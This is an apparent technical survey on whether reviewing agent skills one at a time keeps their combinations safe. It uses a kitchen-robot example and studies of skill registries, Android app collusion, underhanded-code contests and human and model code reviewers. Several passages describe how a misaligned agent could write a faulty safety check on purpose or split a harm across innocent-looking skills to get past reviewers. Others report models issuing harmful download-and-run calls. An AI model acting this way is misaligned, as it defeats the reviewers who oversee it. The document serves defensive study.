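The order matters unless $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are all the same invariant. The contract for `preheat` could require that nothing flammable is on the burner. Its code could then stay as it is, but whoever reviews a task program must show that the requirement holds when the program calls `preheat`. They can do this from the contracts, without rereading the skills. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof that a sequence of steps is safe if each step meets its conditions.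 It also outlines versions for parallel tools and for agents that see only part of the state, but those don't have machine-checked proofs yet.

Assume-guarantee reasoning extends contracts to cover conditions that the rest of the system must supply. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a separate service provides valid information about the authorized limit, and guarantees that the agent stays within that limit.

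Suppose that two components have assumptions $A_1$ and $A_2$ and guarantees $G_1$ and $G_2$, each written as a set of possible behaviors. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) gives the contract for the combination:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)}$$

The combination must meet both guarantees. The second term in $A$, the complement of $G$, covers behaviors that correct components never produce, so the surroundings don't have to rule them out. For example, `put_away_towel` assumes that the drop-off spot isn't a burner. If a repaired `reset_dropoff` guarantees this and no other skill changes the spot, the surroundings don't have to ensure it.

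A contract only helps if the system enforces it or someone proves that the code meets it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of contracts for calls to language models, distinguishes three levels. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest, because nothing verifies it. A check in the code is stronger, and withholding the capability is strongest. For example, a kitchen robot might have an instruction not to heat towels, a check before `turn_on`, or no access to the burners.

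A single unchecked skill can also break the induction. In the *Skill-V* (2026) library, skills can carry executable contracts, but a skill can guide the agent while its contract is still pending.

### Gaps in the invariant

A towel can scorch without breaking the kitchen's original rule, because a burner that someone turned off a minute ago is still hot. The induction is still valid, but it protects the wrong rule. The stricter rule happens to cover hot burners, but it doesn't prevent the robot from hanging the towel over a space heater, so somebody has to think of each kind of harm and write it down.

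The code must also be able to observe the state the rule mentions. A repaired `preheat` could use a camera and an image classifier to check the burner for flammable objects, but they might miss a towel behind a pot. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about payments: a record of spending within budget doesn't establish that the service charged no additional fees. A proof shows only that the program fits a model of the world, and the model may be wrong.

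This matters especially if the agent writes its own sensing code. In the *SEAR* study, an agent accidentally wrote itself an unreliable success detector. A misaligned agent could deliberately write a faulty flammability check, which would undermine the invariant without any change to `preheat`. The reviewer should therefore examine that check if the agent writes it.

An invariant also can't require that something eventually happens. No single state breaks the rule "every burner that the robot turns on must later go off", because the robot could still turn the burner off later. Every skill could therefore pass review and a burner could still stay on all night. If the state includes a timer, an invariant can set a deadline instead, such as "no burner has been on for more than an hour". But something must then turn off the burner when the hour is up, even if no skill is running.

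### Secrecy involves more than one run

Suppose a care robot can see a patient's medicine cabinet and also posts a shopping list that delivery staff can read. The robot has leaked information if the list would have been different with different medicines in the cabinet. A reviewer has to compare two runs to check this, because a single list of bread, tissues and orange juice doesn't show whether it would have changed.

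Noninterference is the requirement that secrets make no difference to what the public can see. For a deterministic system, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way, it can be written as a condition on every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{public inputs}(t) = \text{public inputs}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{public outputs}(t) = \text{public outputs}(t')$$

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such requirements. A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a set of traces. A system has the property if all its traces are in the set. Invariants are trace properties, because a reviewer can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of traces is one of the members. Noninterference must be stated as a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable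 can depend on which other runs are possible. So must some service agreements, such as a promise about average response time.

For skills that run strictly one after another, a reviewer can often still use induction. The reviewer compares two copies of the robot that differ only in their secrets, and takes as the invariant that the copies agree on everything public. If every skill preserves this agreement, and the choice of the next skill never depends on a secret, every sequence preserves it too. Schneider's talk *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how this technique, called self-composition, turns some hyperproperties into ordinary properties that existing tools can check.

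The argument can fail for components that run at the same time, exchange messages and behave unpredictably. Daryl McCullough studied this in the 1980s, when governments wanted computers that could handle documents at several levels of classification. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) addressed the effects of connecting such systems, and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) continued that work. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) summarizes the result that two systems can each satisfy noninterference while their combination does not.

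A standard illustration uses two machines that count secret messages. Each machine receives secret messages and sends some of its own at random. At some point it publicly announces whether the total sent and received is odd or even. By itself, the announcement reveals nothing about the messages it received, because the machine may have sent an odd or an even number.

The two machines can be connected so that each sends its secret messages only to the other and both stop counting at the same moment. Both machines count every message between them, so their announcements always agree if no secret message arrives from outside. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", anyone listening knows that at least one secret message came in. The random messages that hid the total in each machine don't hide this difference, because both machines count them.

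This happens only when messages flow in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and also showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving it. Another solution is to require a stronger property of each component. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes one, restrictiveness, which a combined system has whenever all its parts have it. The simple induction doesn't cover robot skills that run in the background and exchange messages, so a reviewer has reason to check for them.

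### Spera's capability hypergraph

A safe combination is much harder to guarantee if "safe" only means that a component can't cause the harm by itself. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, analyzes this weaker test with a capability hypergraph, which has a set $V$ of capabilities and a list $R$ of rules. A rule $(S, T)$ adds all the capabilities in $T$ if every capability in $S$ is present, and otherwise does nothing. An ordinary graph can't directly express the requirement that several capabilities be present together, because each arrow only goes from one point to another.

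The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains everything that follows from it. To compute it, start with $C_0 = A$ and keep applying the rules until nothing changes:

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\, T : (S,T) \in R,\ S \subseteq C_i \,\}$$

If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, a set $A$ of capabilities is safe when $\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset$. Spera proves that the union of two safe sets need not be safe. The proof needs only two capabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden capability $f$, and the rule $(\{u_1,u_2\},\{f\})$. The sets $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are safe because each lacks one of the rule's inputs, but their union contains both and reaches $f$.

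For the kitchen, let $p$ be putting a towel at the drop-off spot, $r$ moving that spot to a hob, $h$ heating the hob, and $f$ a burning towel. The rule is $(\{p,r,h\},\{f\})$. The closures are:

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{p,r\})=\{p,r\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{p,h\})=\{p,h\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{r,h\})=\{r,h\}$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{p,r,h\})=\{p,r,h,f\}$$

Someone who checks every pair finds nothing wrong, because each pair lacks one of the three inputs. Pair checks can miss a harmful combination even when no rule has more than two inputs. For instance, $p$ and $r$ could give $d$, the ability to leave a towel on a hob, and $d$ and $h$ could give $f$, so starting the fire would still take all three skills.

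Spera calls the counterexample minimal and acknowledges that the phenomenon is not mathematically new. Researchers already knew it from formal logic and from Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes, and security specialists have long studied attacks that combine permissions. Spera's claimed contribution is applying the observation to AI agents. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent filing on the methods. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which measures risky combinations of skill packages, uses the theorem only to decide what to count.

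Spera concludes more broadly that "any architecture relying solely on component-level safety guarantees is structurally incomplete". This is too strong, because the induction above is a component-level guarantee that extends to combinations. In the hypergraph, `preheat` counts as safe because it can't start a fire without the other two skills, but it fails the invariant test because another skill may already have left a towel on the burner. The theorem is a good reason to reject the hypergraph's weaker test, but not to reject all local review.

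The hypergraph is also useful only if it contains the right rule. Somebody must already know that these three capabilities together lead to a fire, which is much the same knowledge as the invariant requires. The closure doesn't depend on the order of events, so it flags the three kitchen skills even if the towel is already on the shelf when the drop-off spot moves.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up by Spera, confirms that adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. If the agent writes a new skill that clears the hob before heating, the set is still unsafe in the model until someone changes the rule or the capabilities assigned to the old skills.

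### Checking one combination or listing them all

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. The three kitchen capabilities form one. *Safety is Non-Compositional* claims to prove that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete. If this were right, no known algorithm could do it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size), and most computer scientists believe none exists.

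The claim appears to be wrong. We can test a set $B$ by checking that $\mathrm{cl}(B)$ contains something forbidden, and that $\mathrm{cl}(B \setminus \{b\})$ contains nothing forbidden for each element $b$ of $B$. Smaller subsets don't need checking, since every subset of a safe set is safe. This takes $|B|+1$ closures, or four for the kitchen. Spera's own algorithm computes each closure in time $O(n+mk)$, where $n$ is the number of capabilities, $m$ the number of rules, and $k$ the largest number of inputs to a rule. The test therefore takes polynomial time, so the problem can't be coNP-complete unless P = NP.

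The error seems to come from a related problem about transversals. A transversal of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a transversal. Spera's hardness proof starts from the claim that recognizing one minimal transversal is coNP-complete, and cites Eiter and Gottlob. But recognizing one is also easy, by the same method of removing one element at a time. *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* (Eiter, Gottlob and Makino, 2002) describes a different problem as open, that of deciding whether a given list contains all the minimal transversals.

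Another of Spera's results, Theorem 8.4, fails on the paper's own example. The theorem is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. In the three-capability example, adding $u_2$ to the empty set gains one capability, but adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two, $u_2$ and $f$. Harmful combinations are cases of increasing returns. Neither mistake affects the proof that safe sets are not closed under union.

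Checking one combination takes little work, but a library of 200 skills has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At one minute each, a person would need about 330 hours for the pairs and nearly 22,000 hours for the triples, which is roughly eleven years of full-time work. One more skill adds 200 pairs and 19,900 triples, but with a suitable invariant, the reviewer has to check only the new skill.

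Once someone has written the rules, a program can compute the closure of the whole library instead of checking the triples one by one. If the closure contains nothing forbidden, every smaller combination is safe under those rules. If it contains something forbidden, the program can try removing each skill once, leaving it out if the remaining set is still unsafe and putting it back otherwise. This takes at most 201 closures and produces a minimal unsafe set that a reviewer can examine.

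A complete list of such sets is harder to produce and may be very long. If 20 skills can put away a towel, 20 others can move the drop-off spot and another 20 can heat a hob, the kitchen rule alone gives 8,000 minimal combinations. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, show that no algorithm can list all minimal transversals in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles require exponential time.

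Their result is about transversals, but it carries over to skill libraries through a construction in Spera's paper. The minimal unsafe sets in that construction are exactly the minimal transversals, provided the sets can contain only skills and not the capabilities that skills produce together. A reviewer who finds and repairs one unsafe combination at a time can avoid making the full list, because one repair may eliminate thousands of its entries. In the kitchen example, keeping the drop-off spot off the burners would eliminate all 8,000.

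## How often do individually harmless skills form a dangerous set?

*When Safe Skills Collide* (May 2026) gives a rough estimate that 4% of pairs of individually acceptable skills in a public registry of skill packages were risky together. Those skills were for coding agents, so the figure may not apply to a library that an agent wrote for its own robot. The estimate also depends heavily on how the researchers defined "acceptable" and "risky".

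### Eight labels and ten forbidden combinations

The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries they found in the registry, ClawHub, and got 1,520. Their measurement system, SkillReact, labeled each skill with what it can do. There are eight of these capability labels: reads files, writes files, sends data out, accepts network connections, reads environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords), starts other programs, accesses credentials, and reads system information. "Sends data out" covers any outgoing connection, including a download.

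SkillReact assigns the labels by searching each skill's code and description for fixed text patterns. A web address in the code is enough for the label "sends data out", and so is the phrase "call an API" in the description. The researchers chose broad patterns to miss little, and they expected many false alarms.

They also listed ten forbidden combinations of labels. SkillReact flags a single skill if its labels include one of these combinations. It flags a pair if the two skills' labels together include one but neither skill's labels do alone. For example, a skill that only reads files and a skill that only sends data out both pass individually, but the pair is flagged as possible data theft.

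More than half of the skills, 869, failed by themselves. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%). A flagged pair can match several combinations, so the counts below add up to 78,878. The last column comes from an audit of 20 matches per combination.

| Forbidden combination | Labels | Flagged pairs | Valid, of 20 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | reads files, sends data out | 33,708 | 2 |
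| Environment theft | reads environment, sends data out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | accesses credentials, sends data out | 13,568 | 5 |
| "Lethal trifecta" | accesses credentials, reads files, sends data out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | reads system information, sends data out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | reads environment, starts programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | writes files, starts programs | 1,022 | 5 |
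| Dropper | sends data out, writes files, starts programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | accesses credentials, sends data out, starts programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | accepts connections, starts programs | 56 | 1 |

The data-theft count is the number of skills that can read files multiplied by the number that can send data out. No skill that passes alone can do both, so every file reader forms a flagged pair with every sender. The published counts fit 159 file readers and 212 senders, because 159 × 212 = 33,708. The same 212 senders and 64 skills with access to credentials give the 13,568 pairs for credential theft. The 22% therefore mostly reflects how common a few abilities are, and it isn't evidence that any file reader actually passes data to a sender.

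### From flagged pairs to real risks

To estimate how many matches were real risks, the researchers audited 200 of them, drawn at random within each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read both skills in each match and gave a verdict, and a human auditor made the final decision. A match was valid if both skills actually had the capabilities they were labeled with and the harm was plausible. Many matches failed because a label came from a passing mention, such as a note that a skill needs no API keys.

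The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. The combinations differ greatly in size, so the researchers weighted each one by its share of all the matches:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_i w_i\,\hat{p}_i = 18.2\%$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the valid share of the 20 audited matches for combination $i$, and $w_i$ is that combination's share of the 78,878 matches. The 95% interval runs from 11.3% to 27.4%. Data theft has a weight of 42.7%, and only two of its 20 audited matches were valid, so one more valid match would have raised the estimate by about two percentage points.

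The audit was also not fully independent. The auditor, one of the researchers, saw both models' verdicts first and never overruled them on the 159 matches where they agreed. The models disagreed on 23 of the 39 valid matches, so more than half of the confirmed risks depend on one person's decision.

If 18.2% of all 78,878 matches are valid, there are about 14,400 valid matches. If each belonged to a different pair, 6.8% of all pairs would be risky. This is the estimate's upper bound, since some valid matches may belong to the same pair. The 4% figure assumes that flagged pairs are valid at the same rate as matches. Since 22.25% of pairs were flagged, 18.2% of those is 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600. The true share could be lower still if the valid matches cluster in pairs that match several combinations.

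### A check at installation

The researchers turned the same labels into a checker that runs when a user installs a new skill. Let $U$ be all the labels of the skills already installed, $C$ the labels of the new one, and $f$ a forbidden combination. The checker raises an alarm if

$$f \subseteq U \cup C \quad\text{and}\quad f \not\subseteq U$$

In words, the new skill completes a forbidden combination that the installed skills didn't already have. The checker blocks the installation if the researchers rated that combination critical, as they did credential theft, and otherwise gives a warning. A second mode lists each installed skill that forms a forbidden pair with the new one, along with the text that triggered the labels. Both modes take less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills.

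The first mode warns only once for each combination. After a user has accepted one file reader and one sender, it gives no warning for later data-theft pairs, although the second mode still lists them. Most libraries would reach that point quickly, since by the counts above, ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would include at least one file reader and one sender about 92% of the time. Only 2 of the 20 data-theft matches in the audit were valid, so most users would get a single early data-theft warning from the first mode, and it would probably be false.

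Blocking has a similar drawback. Only 5 of the 20 audited matches for credential theft were valid, so about three in four blocks for credential theft would be mistaken. The second mode is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies two specific skills to read together.

### Do models act on these combinations?

A risky pair does no harm until an agent uses it. The researchers gave Claude models the text of real skills from dropper pairs and directly asked them to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued a harmful tool call in all 39 trials. It issued both the download and the run commands in 36 trials and only the download in the other three. The experiment recorded which commands the models issued, not whether the commands succeeded.

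In a repeat with stricter isolation and nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued both steps every time. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download in eight trials and refused in the ninth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. This ranking didn't hold in a separate set of trials that used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, where Sonnet 4.6 issued a forbidden call in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4.

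The researchers then tested whether the skills had anything to do with it. They made the same request to six models from other companies and changed only which skills the prompt contained:

| Skills in the prompt | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the dropper pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the dropper pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
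| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The dropper pair made compliance no more likely than an unrelated pair did, and the models complied most often with no skills at all. This control didn't include the Claude models, and it measured written replies, not tool calls. It is still a strong reason not to treat Haiku's 39 out of 39 as a measure of how dangerous the pairs are. The request stated the harmful action openly, so the result depends mainly on whether a model refuses. In every trial, the Claude models also had a command line, which can download and run a program without either skill.

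In robot libraries too, if a task program can call every primitive directly, a malicious agent may not need stored skills, and removing a risky pair of skills from the library would not stop it.

### When nobody asks for the harm

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested a case closer to the kitchen example, in which an agent may combine two skills although the instructions don't tell it to. They define skill composition risk as the risk that skills judged safe in isolation cause unsafe changes when an agent uses them together in a shared context. For a path $\pi$, a sequence of skills that the agent might use in context $h$, they write

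$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h)\,q_\pi(h)$$

Here $a_\pi(h)$ is the probability that the agent follows the path, and $q_\pi(h)$ is the probability that following it leads to harm. If a kitchen robot ran its three skills in the dangerous order on one evening in fifty, and half of those evenings ended with a burned towel, the risk would be 1% per evening. SkillReact's pair counts don't measure either probability.

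In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues built 150 cases in a simulated environment, each with one skill that could find a target, such as a file or a device, and another that could change it. Nine models attempted each case five times under each condition. No trial ended in harm when the agent had only the finding skill, and an average of 1.4% of trials did when it had only the changing skill. With both skills and neutral instructions, the average was 33.6%. Explicit instructions to use both skills raised it only to 35.9%.

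A trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on that same target, so the finding skill alone could never meet that condition. This makes the contrast with single skills less impressive than it looks. The differences between models are more informative, since all nine had the same skills and neutral instructions. DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. A reviewer who approved a pair because one model used it safely would have to review it again if the operator changed models.

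Two further experiments gave high rates that are harder to attribute to combinations of harmless skills. In one, an agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. Across five models, the installation rate rose from 1.1% to 83.9% when another skill had first given it a favorable security review. The increase shows a serious weakness in the agents, but the installed skill was itself harmful, so per-function review might have caught it.

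In the other, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7% when the context was unrelated, 27.0% when it included an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% with a skill that gave strongly worded but non-binding advice. More than half of the increase from 15.7% to 34.0% therefore appeared without any advisory skill. On a subset of 52 cases, the models approved 18.4% of risky requests with a skill that reported only plain findings and 35.1% with the task description alone.

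Xie and colleagues built all these cases to contain a possible harm, so their rates describe what models do when a dangerous combination is available. The rates can't be used to estimate how many such combinations a library contains.

### Android apps that leak data together

Security researchers studied much the same problem on Android phones a decade earlier. Android runs each app in isolation and uses permissions to limit what each app can do, but apps can send each other messages. An app that has permission to read the phone's location can pass the location to one that has permission to use the internet, even if neither app has both permissions.

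In *COVERT* (2015), Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues extracted a formal model of each of more than 500 apps and checked the models together. They reviewed the warnings for 50 open-source apps by hand, and 18 of the 30 warnings were real vulnerabilities. In one, a dictionary app without internet permission could open web pages through a podcast player that didn't check which app sent the request. The dictionary app was benign, but a malicious app could have used the same flaw.

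Bagheri and colleagues also applied rules about dangerous permissions to a collection of known malware. Checking each app separately produced 30 matches, and checking combinations produced 52. Like SkillReact's flagged pairs, the extra 22 are rule matches and don't by themselves show that any apps were working together.

In *MR-Droid*, a 2017 study, Liu, Cai and colleagues looked for working pairs on a much larger scale. They analyzed 11,996 popular free apps and found 12,986,254 pairs that could exchange messages. Their system rated six pairs as high risk for collusion and 169 as medium risk. Manual checks confirmed collusion in all six high-risk pairs and 14 of the medium-risk ones. The total of 20 is a minimum, because the researchers checked only ten of the nearly 13 million low-risk pairs and found no collusion in those.

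These results count two apps as colluding even if nobody planned to harm anyone. One confirmed pair was a popular e-book reader and its own plugin, which scanned the local network on the reader's behalf because the reader lacked the permission. In another pair, an app for construction projects sent users' names, email addresses and passwords to a sister app without the users' knowledge. Liu and colleagues report that the same developer had usually written both apps in a pair.

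Counting pairs can also make a problem look much larger than it is. In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) analyzed 110,150 apps, including 9,944 known malware samples. They found about 1.8 million links through which an app could receive data it had no permission to read. All of these links started from 62 sending apps, so fixing those apps would remove every link. The researchers found no collusion through messages addressed to a named partner, and they note that it is hard to tell a deliberate leak from a careless one.

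Evidence of deliberate collusion was scarce. *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (2016) described it as unclear whether colluding apps existed outside laboratories. Blasco, Chen and colleagues searched more than 50,000 apps in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (2017) and reported one group, which they believed to be the first known case. The apps all contained the same malicious development kit, a package of ready-made code, and coordinated to increase its effect. Because each app contained the malicious code, this isn't a clear example of harm split into harmless parts.

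The scarcity of collusion on Android may be weak evidence about skill libraries, because collusion was inconvenient for attackers there. They had to get the same person to install every app in the set, while many malicious apps passed the checks on their own. In a self-written library, all the skills are already on the same robot. Blasco and colleagues expected collusion to become more attractive as detection of single malicious apps improved, and the same could happen with skills if per-function review became very good.

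### Applying the numbers to a self-written library

Skills in a self-written library often call each other, while many of the flagged ClawHub pairs have no reason to exchange data, so a larger share of the library's pairs are likely to interact. The Android results are consistent with this, since the confirmed pairs usually came from one developer. SkillReact doesn't test this directly, because it didn't compare pairs by the same author with pairs by different authors. The share of flagged pairs did fall from 22.25% to 17.95% when it kept only skills whose authors had at least five in the registry.

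The labels are another weak point. On a sample of 50 skills, the researchers compared SkillReact's labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.17. For "reads files", which is half of the largest forbidden combination, it was only 0.03. Labels for a robot library could be more reliable, because its skills call a known set of primitives that engineers could label by hand.

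SkillReact's results count only pairs, so they can't include a harm that needs three skills, like the kitchen fire. Counting triples would reveal no new kind of danger, because each of SkillReact's three-label combinations contains one of its two-label combinations. For example, every dropper is also a persistent backdoor. Any set of skills with a forbidden combination therefore already contains a flagged skill or pair. The kitchen skills would probably not be flagged at all. `put_away_towel` might get the label "reads files" and `reset_dropoff` the label "writes files", but that combination isn't forbidden, and no label covers heating a burner.

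"Safe" here means only that a skill matched none of the ten combinations. A skill that deletes all of a user's files might be labeled only "writes files" and so count as safe, although anyone who read it would reject it. Some of the risky pairs may therefore contain a skill that per-function review would have caught.

For these reasons, the share of risky pairs in a robot's own library could be well above or below 4%. If it were 4%, a library of 200 skills would contain about 800 risky pairs, and an agent that chose its combinations deliberately would need only one of them.

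## How well do reviewers spot code written to look innocent?

Most of the vulnerabilities discussed so far were accidents. The best public source of code written to fool reviewers is a small group of programming contests in which the winning program looks correct but secretly does something else.

### Contests in underhanded code

Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V Contest around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants had to write a program in C or a related language that appeared to count votes properly but favored one candidate, according to the web page *The Obfuscated V contest*. In one category the program could always miscount. In the other it had to miscount only on election day and pass a kind of acceptance test by producing a correct tally when Horn ran it the day before. Judges then read the code and picked the program that looked most correct, which won if it gave wrong results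 when they ran it.

This contest inspired Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year, entrants had to write a program that did an ordinary data-processing task while secretly causing harm, such as shaving money from financial transactions. Short, readable entries scored higher, because it is harder to hide a flaw in them.

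Entries also gained points if the flaw, once found, could pass for an honest mistake. *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (2014) explains that this mattered especially that year because the program had to leak the existence of a secret surveillance order, and a programmer who did that on purpose would be in serious trouble.

A reviewer who finds a deniable flaw will probably fix it and still trust the author's other work. In the kitchen example, `reset_dropoff` is also deniable.

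The 2015 task came from nuclear disarmament. The program had to compare a radiation measurement from a warhead with a reference and answer only yes or no, and the hidden flaw had to make it accept a fake. Linus Åkesson won with two files that relied on different definitions of the same number type (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*). Each file was consistent by itself, so a reviewer could find the fault only by comparing them.

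The whole program had about 60 lines. A flaw split across two places can therefore go unnoticed even in a small codebase, and a library of 200 skills has far more places to compare.

The contests don't show how often reviewers fail, though, because the judges knew that every entry contained a flaw and the published winners are the best of many attempts.

### Forty entries and five countermeasures

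David Wheeler went through Horn's contest entries more systematically for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, examined 40 entries and picked five simple countermeasures:

- Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects reads and writes outside the permitted memory.
- Restrict macros, which replace pieces of the code before the compiler translates it.
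- Forbid names that a reader could confuse with the digits 0 and 1.
- Use an editor that colors comments differently from code, and reformat the text so that comments can't conceal instructions.
- Turn on the compiler's warnings.

Together, Wheeler's five countermeasures caught 30 of the 40 entries. A thirty-first should have triggered a compiler warning, but the compiler had a bug. Of the remaining nine, Wheeler thought six would look suspicious to a human reviewer. He judged the other three neither suspicious nor detectable with his countermeasures, although he suggested further checks for them. One of the three tested a vote against the same letter twice, which a compiler could easily warn about.

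Finding the flaws by reading was harder than these numbers suggest. Wheeler had the organizer's short descriptions of the attacks, yet he remarks that a flaw can be hard to find even when the reader knows the code is malicious and has a hint about why. The descriptions of four entries were wrong, misleading or about an attack that wasn't in the published code. He excluded one of the four because its published code contained no attack.

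He acknowledges that he knew what to look for before he chose the five countermeasures. They would probably catch a smaller share of new entries, especially if the entrants knew about them. He was also the only reviewer, all the programs were in C or C++, and two of the 40 entries were his own. Some results are predictions because he didn't run AddressSanitizer on every program.

The countermeasures worked because so many entries exploited confusing features of C and common programming mistakes. They would do little for the kitchen robot, because every line of `put_away_towel`, `reset_dropoff` and `preheat` does what it appears to do, so a compiler has nothing to warn about. The robot's code is more like the entries in a separate contest for cryptographic code, where many winners exploited weaknesses in the method rather than in the programming language. Wheeler concludes that specialists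 have to review such code in depth, which for the kitchen would mean someone who looks for fire hazards.

A later underhanded-code contest, held in 2017 for Solidity, led to changes in the language itself. Solidity is used to write programs that run on blockchains and often control money. Many entries gave new meanings to names that the language already used. According to Wheeler, Solidity's developers had added some warnings about this shortly before the contest, and afterwards they changed the language and its compiler further to expose such tricks. They found another common trick harder to prevent through the language. Whoever runs a skill library has similar control over which primitives and language features the skills may use.

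Wheeler also quotes the organizer of a JavaScript contest, who admitted he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. In a skill library, the agent usually writes the comments and the description as well as the code. A reviewer could therefore read the code first, without the comments or description, and then check whether the description matches.

### Experiments with human reviewers

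Controlled experiments can measure how often reviewers miss flaws that researchers planted. These flaws are common mistakes rather than code designed to mislead, so reviewers would probably miss deliberately deceptive code more often than the results suggest.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes an experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. Many more found it when the experimenters told them that the code contained a vulnerability, so a lack of knowledge explains only some of the misses.

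*Less is More* (2022) tested whether instructions have a similar effect. About 150 participants reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities. One exposed a password hash (a scrambled form of a password) in the program's logs, and 37% of participants found it. For the other, the figure was 53%. Nearly 40% found neither, and 43 people found both.

Participants who were instructed to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than those who weren't. A participant who missed the flaws explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Among those who had the instructions but still missed the password flaw, six said they had overlooked it and four said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

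An easy way to improve the review of a skill library is to ask reviewers explicitly about harm. The automated code review in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* checked for five kinds of problem, none related to harm, so it resembles the condition without security instructions.

Telling reviewers that a flaw is present, as the experiment did, is harder in a real library, where most skills will be harmless. Reviewers who heard the same warning about every skill would probably stop believing it or start reporting harmless code.

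"Focus on security" is also a vague instruction when the code controls a robot. A reviewer given that instruction might check `preheat` for password theft and not consider that a towel could be on the burner. A specific question, such as "What could be on this burner when it comes on?", would be more useful, but someone has to know enough to ask it.

### Language models as reviewers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight current models on a harder and more realistic task. They collected 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Each model reviewed one change at a time, with the developer's message about it and the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight, judged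 the reviews and credited a finding only if it explained the real cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Opus 5.5's reviews instead, the verdicts differed in only seven cases.

Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found between 74% and 78% of the 265 vulnerabilities, and the differences were too small to rank them. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. Every model except MiniMax M3 had a higher detection rate than the human participants in *Less is More*, but the flaws and conditions were too different for a fair comparison.

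The result most relevant to harmful combinations is that the models missed more flaws when the cause was spread over several files. On average, they found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it lay in five or more. The gap remained when Yang and colleagues compared changes of similar size. They didn't assign flaws to files at random, so something else about the widely spread flaws may have made them harder to find.

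This drop happened even though the models could open every file. A reviewer who sees only one function at a time would presumably do worse. One test case, from the software Wasmtime, has much the same structure as Åkesson's winning entry. After a change, one part of the program expected one kind of index number, but a caller that nobody had updated still supplied another.

The models also found only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three in four memory errors. Harm from robot skills written in Python would mostly come from their logic, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

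In 68% of the cases where a model missed a flaw, it reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) studies the same kind of failure in reviews of proposed changes, where a reviewer can correctly reject a harmful change without identifying what makes it harmful.

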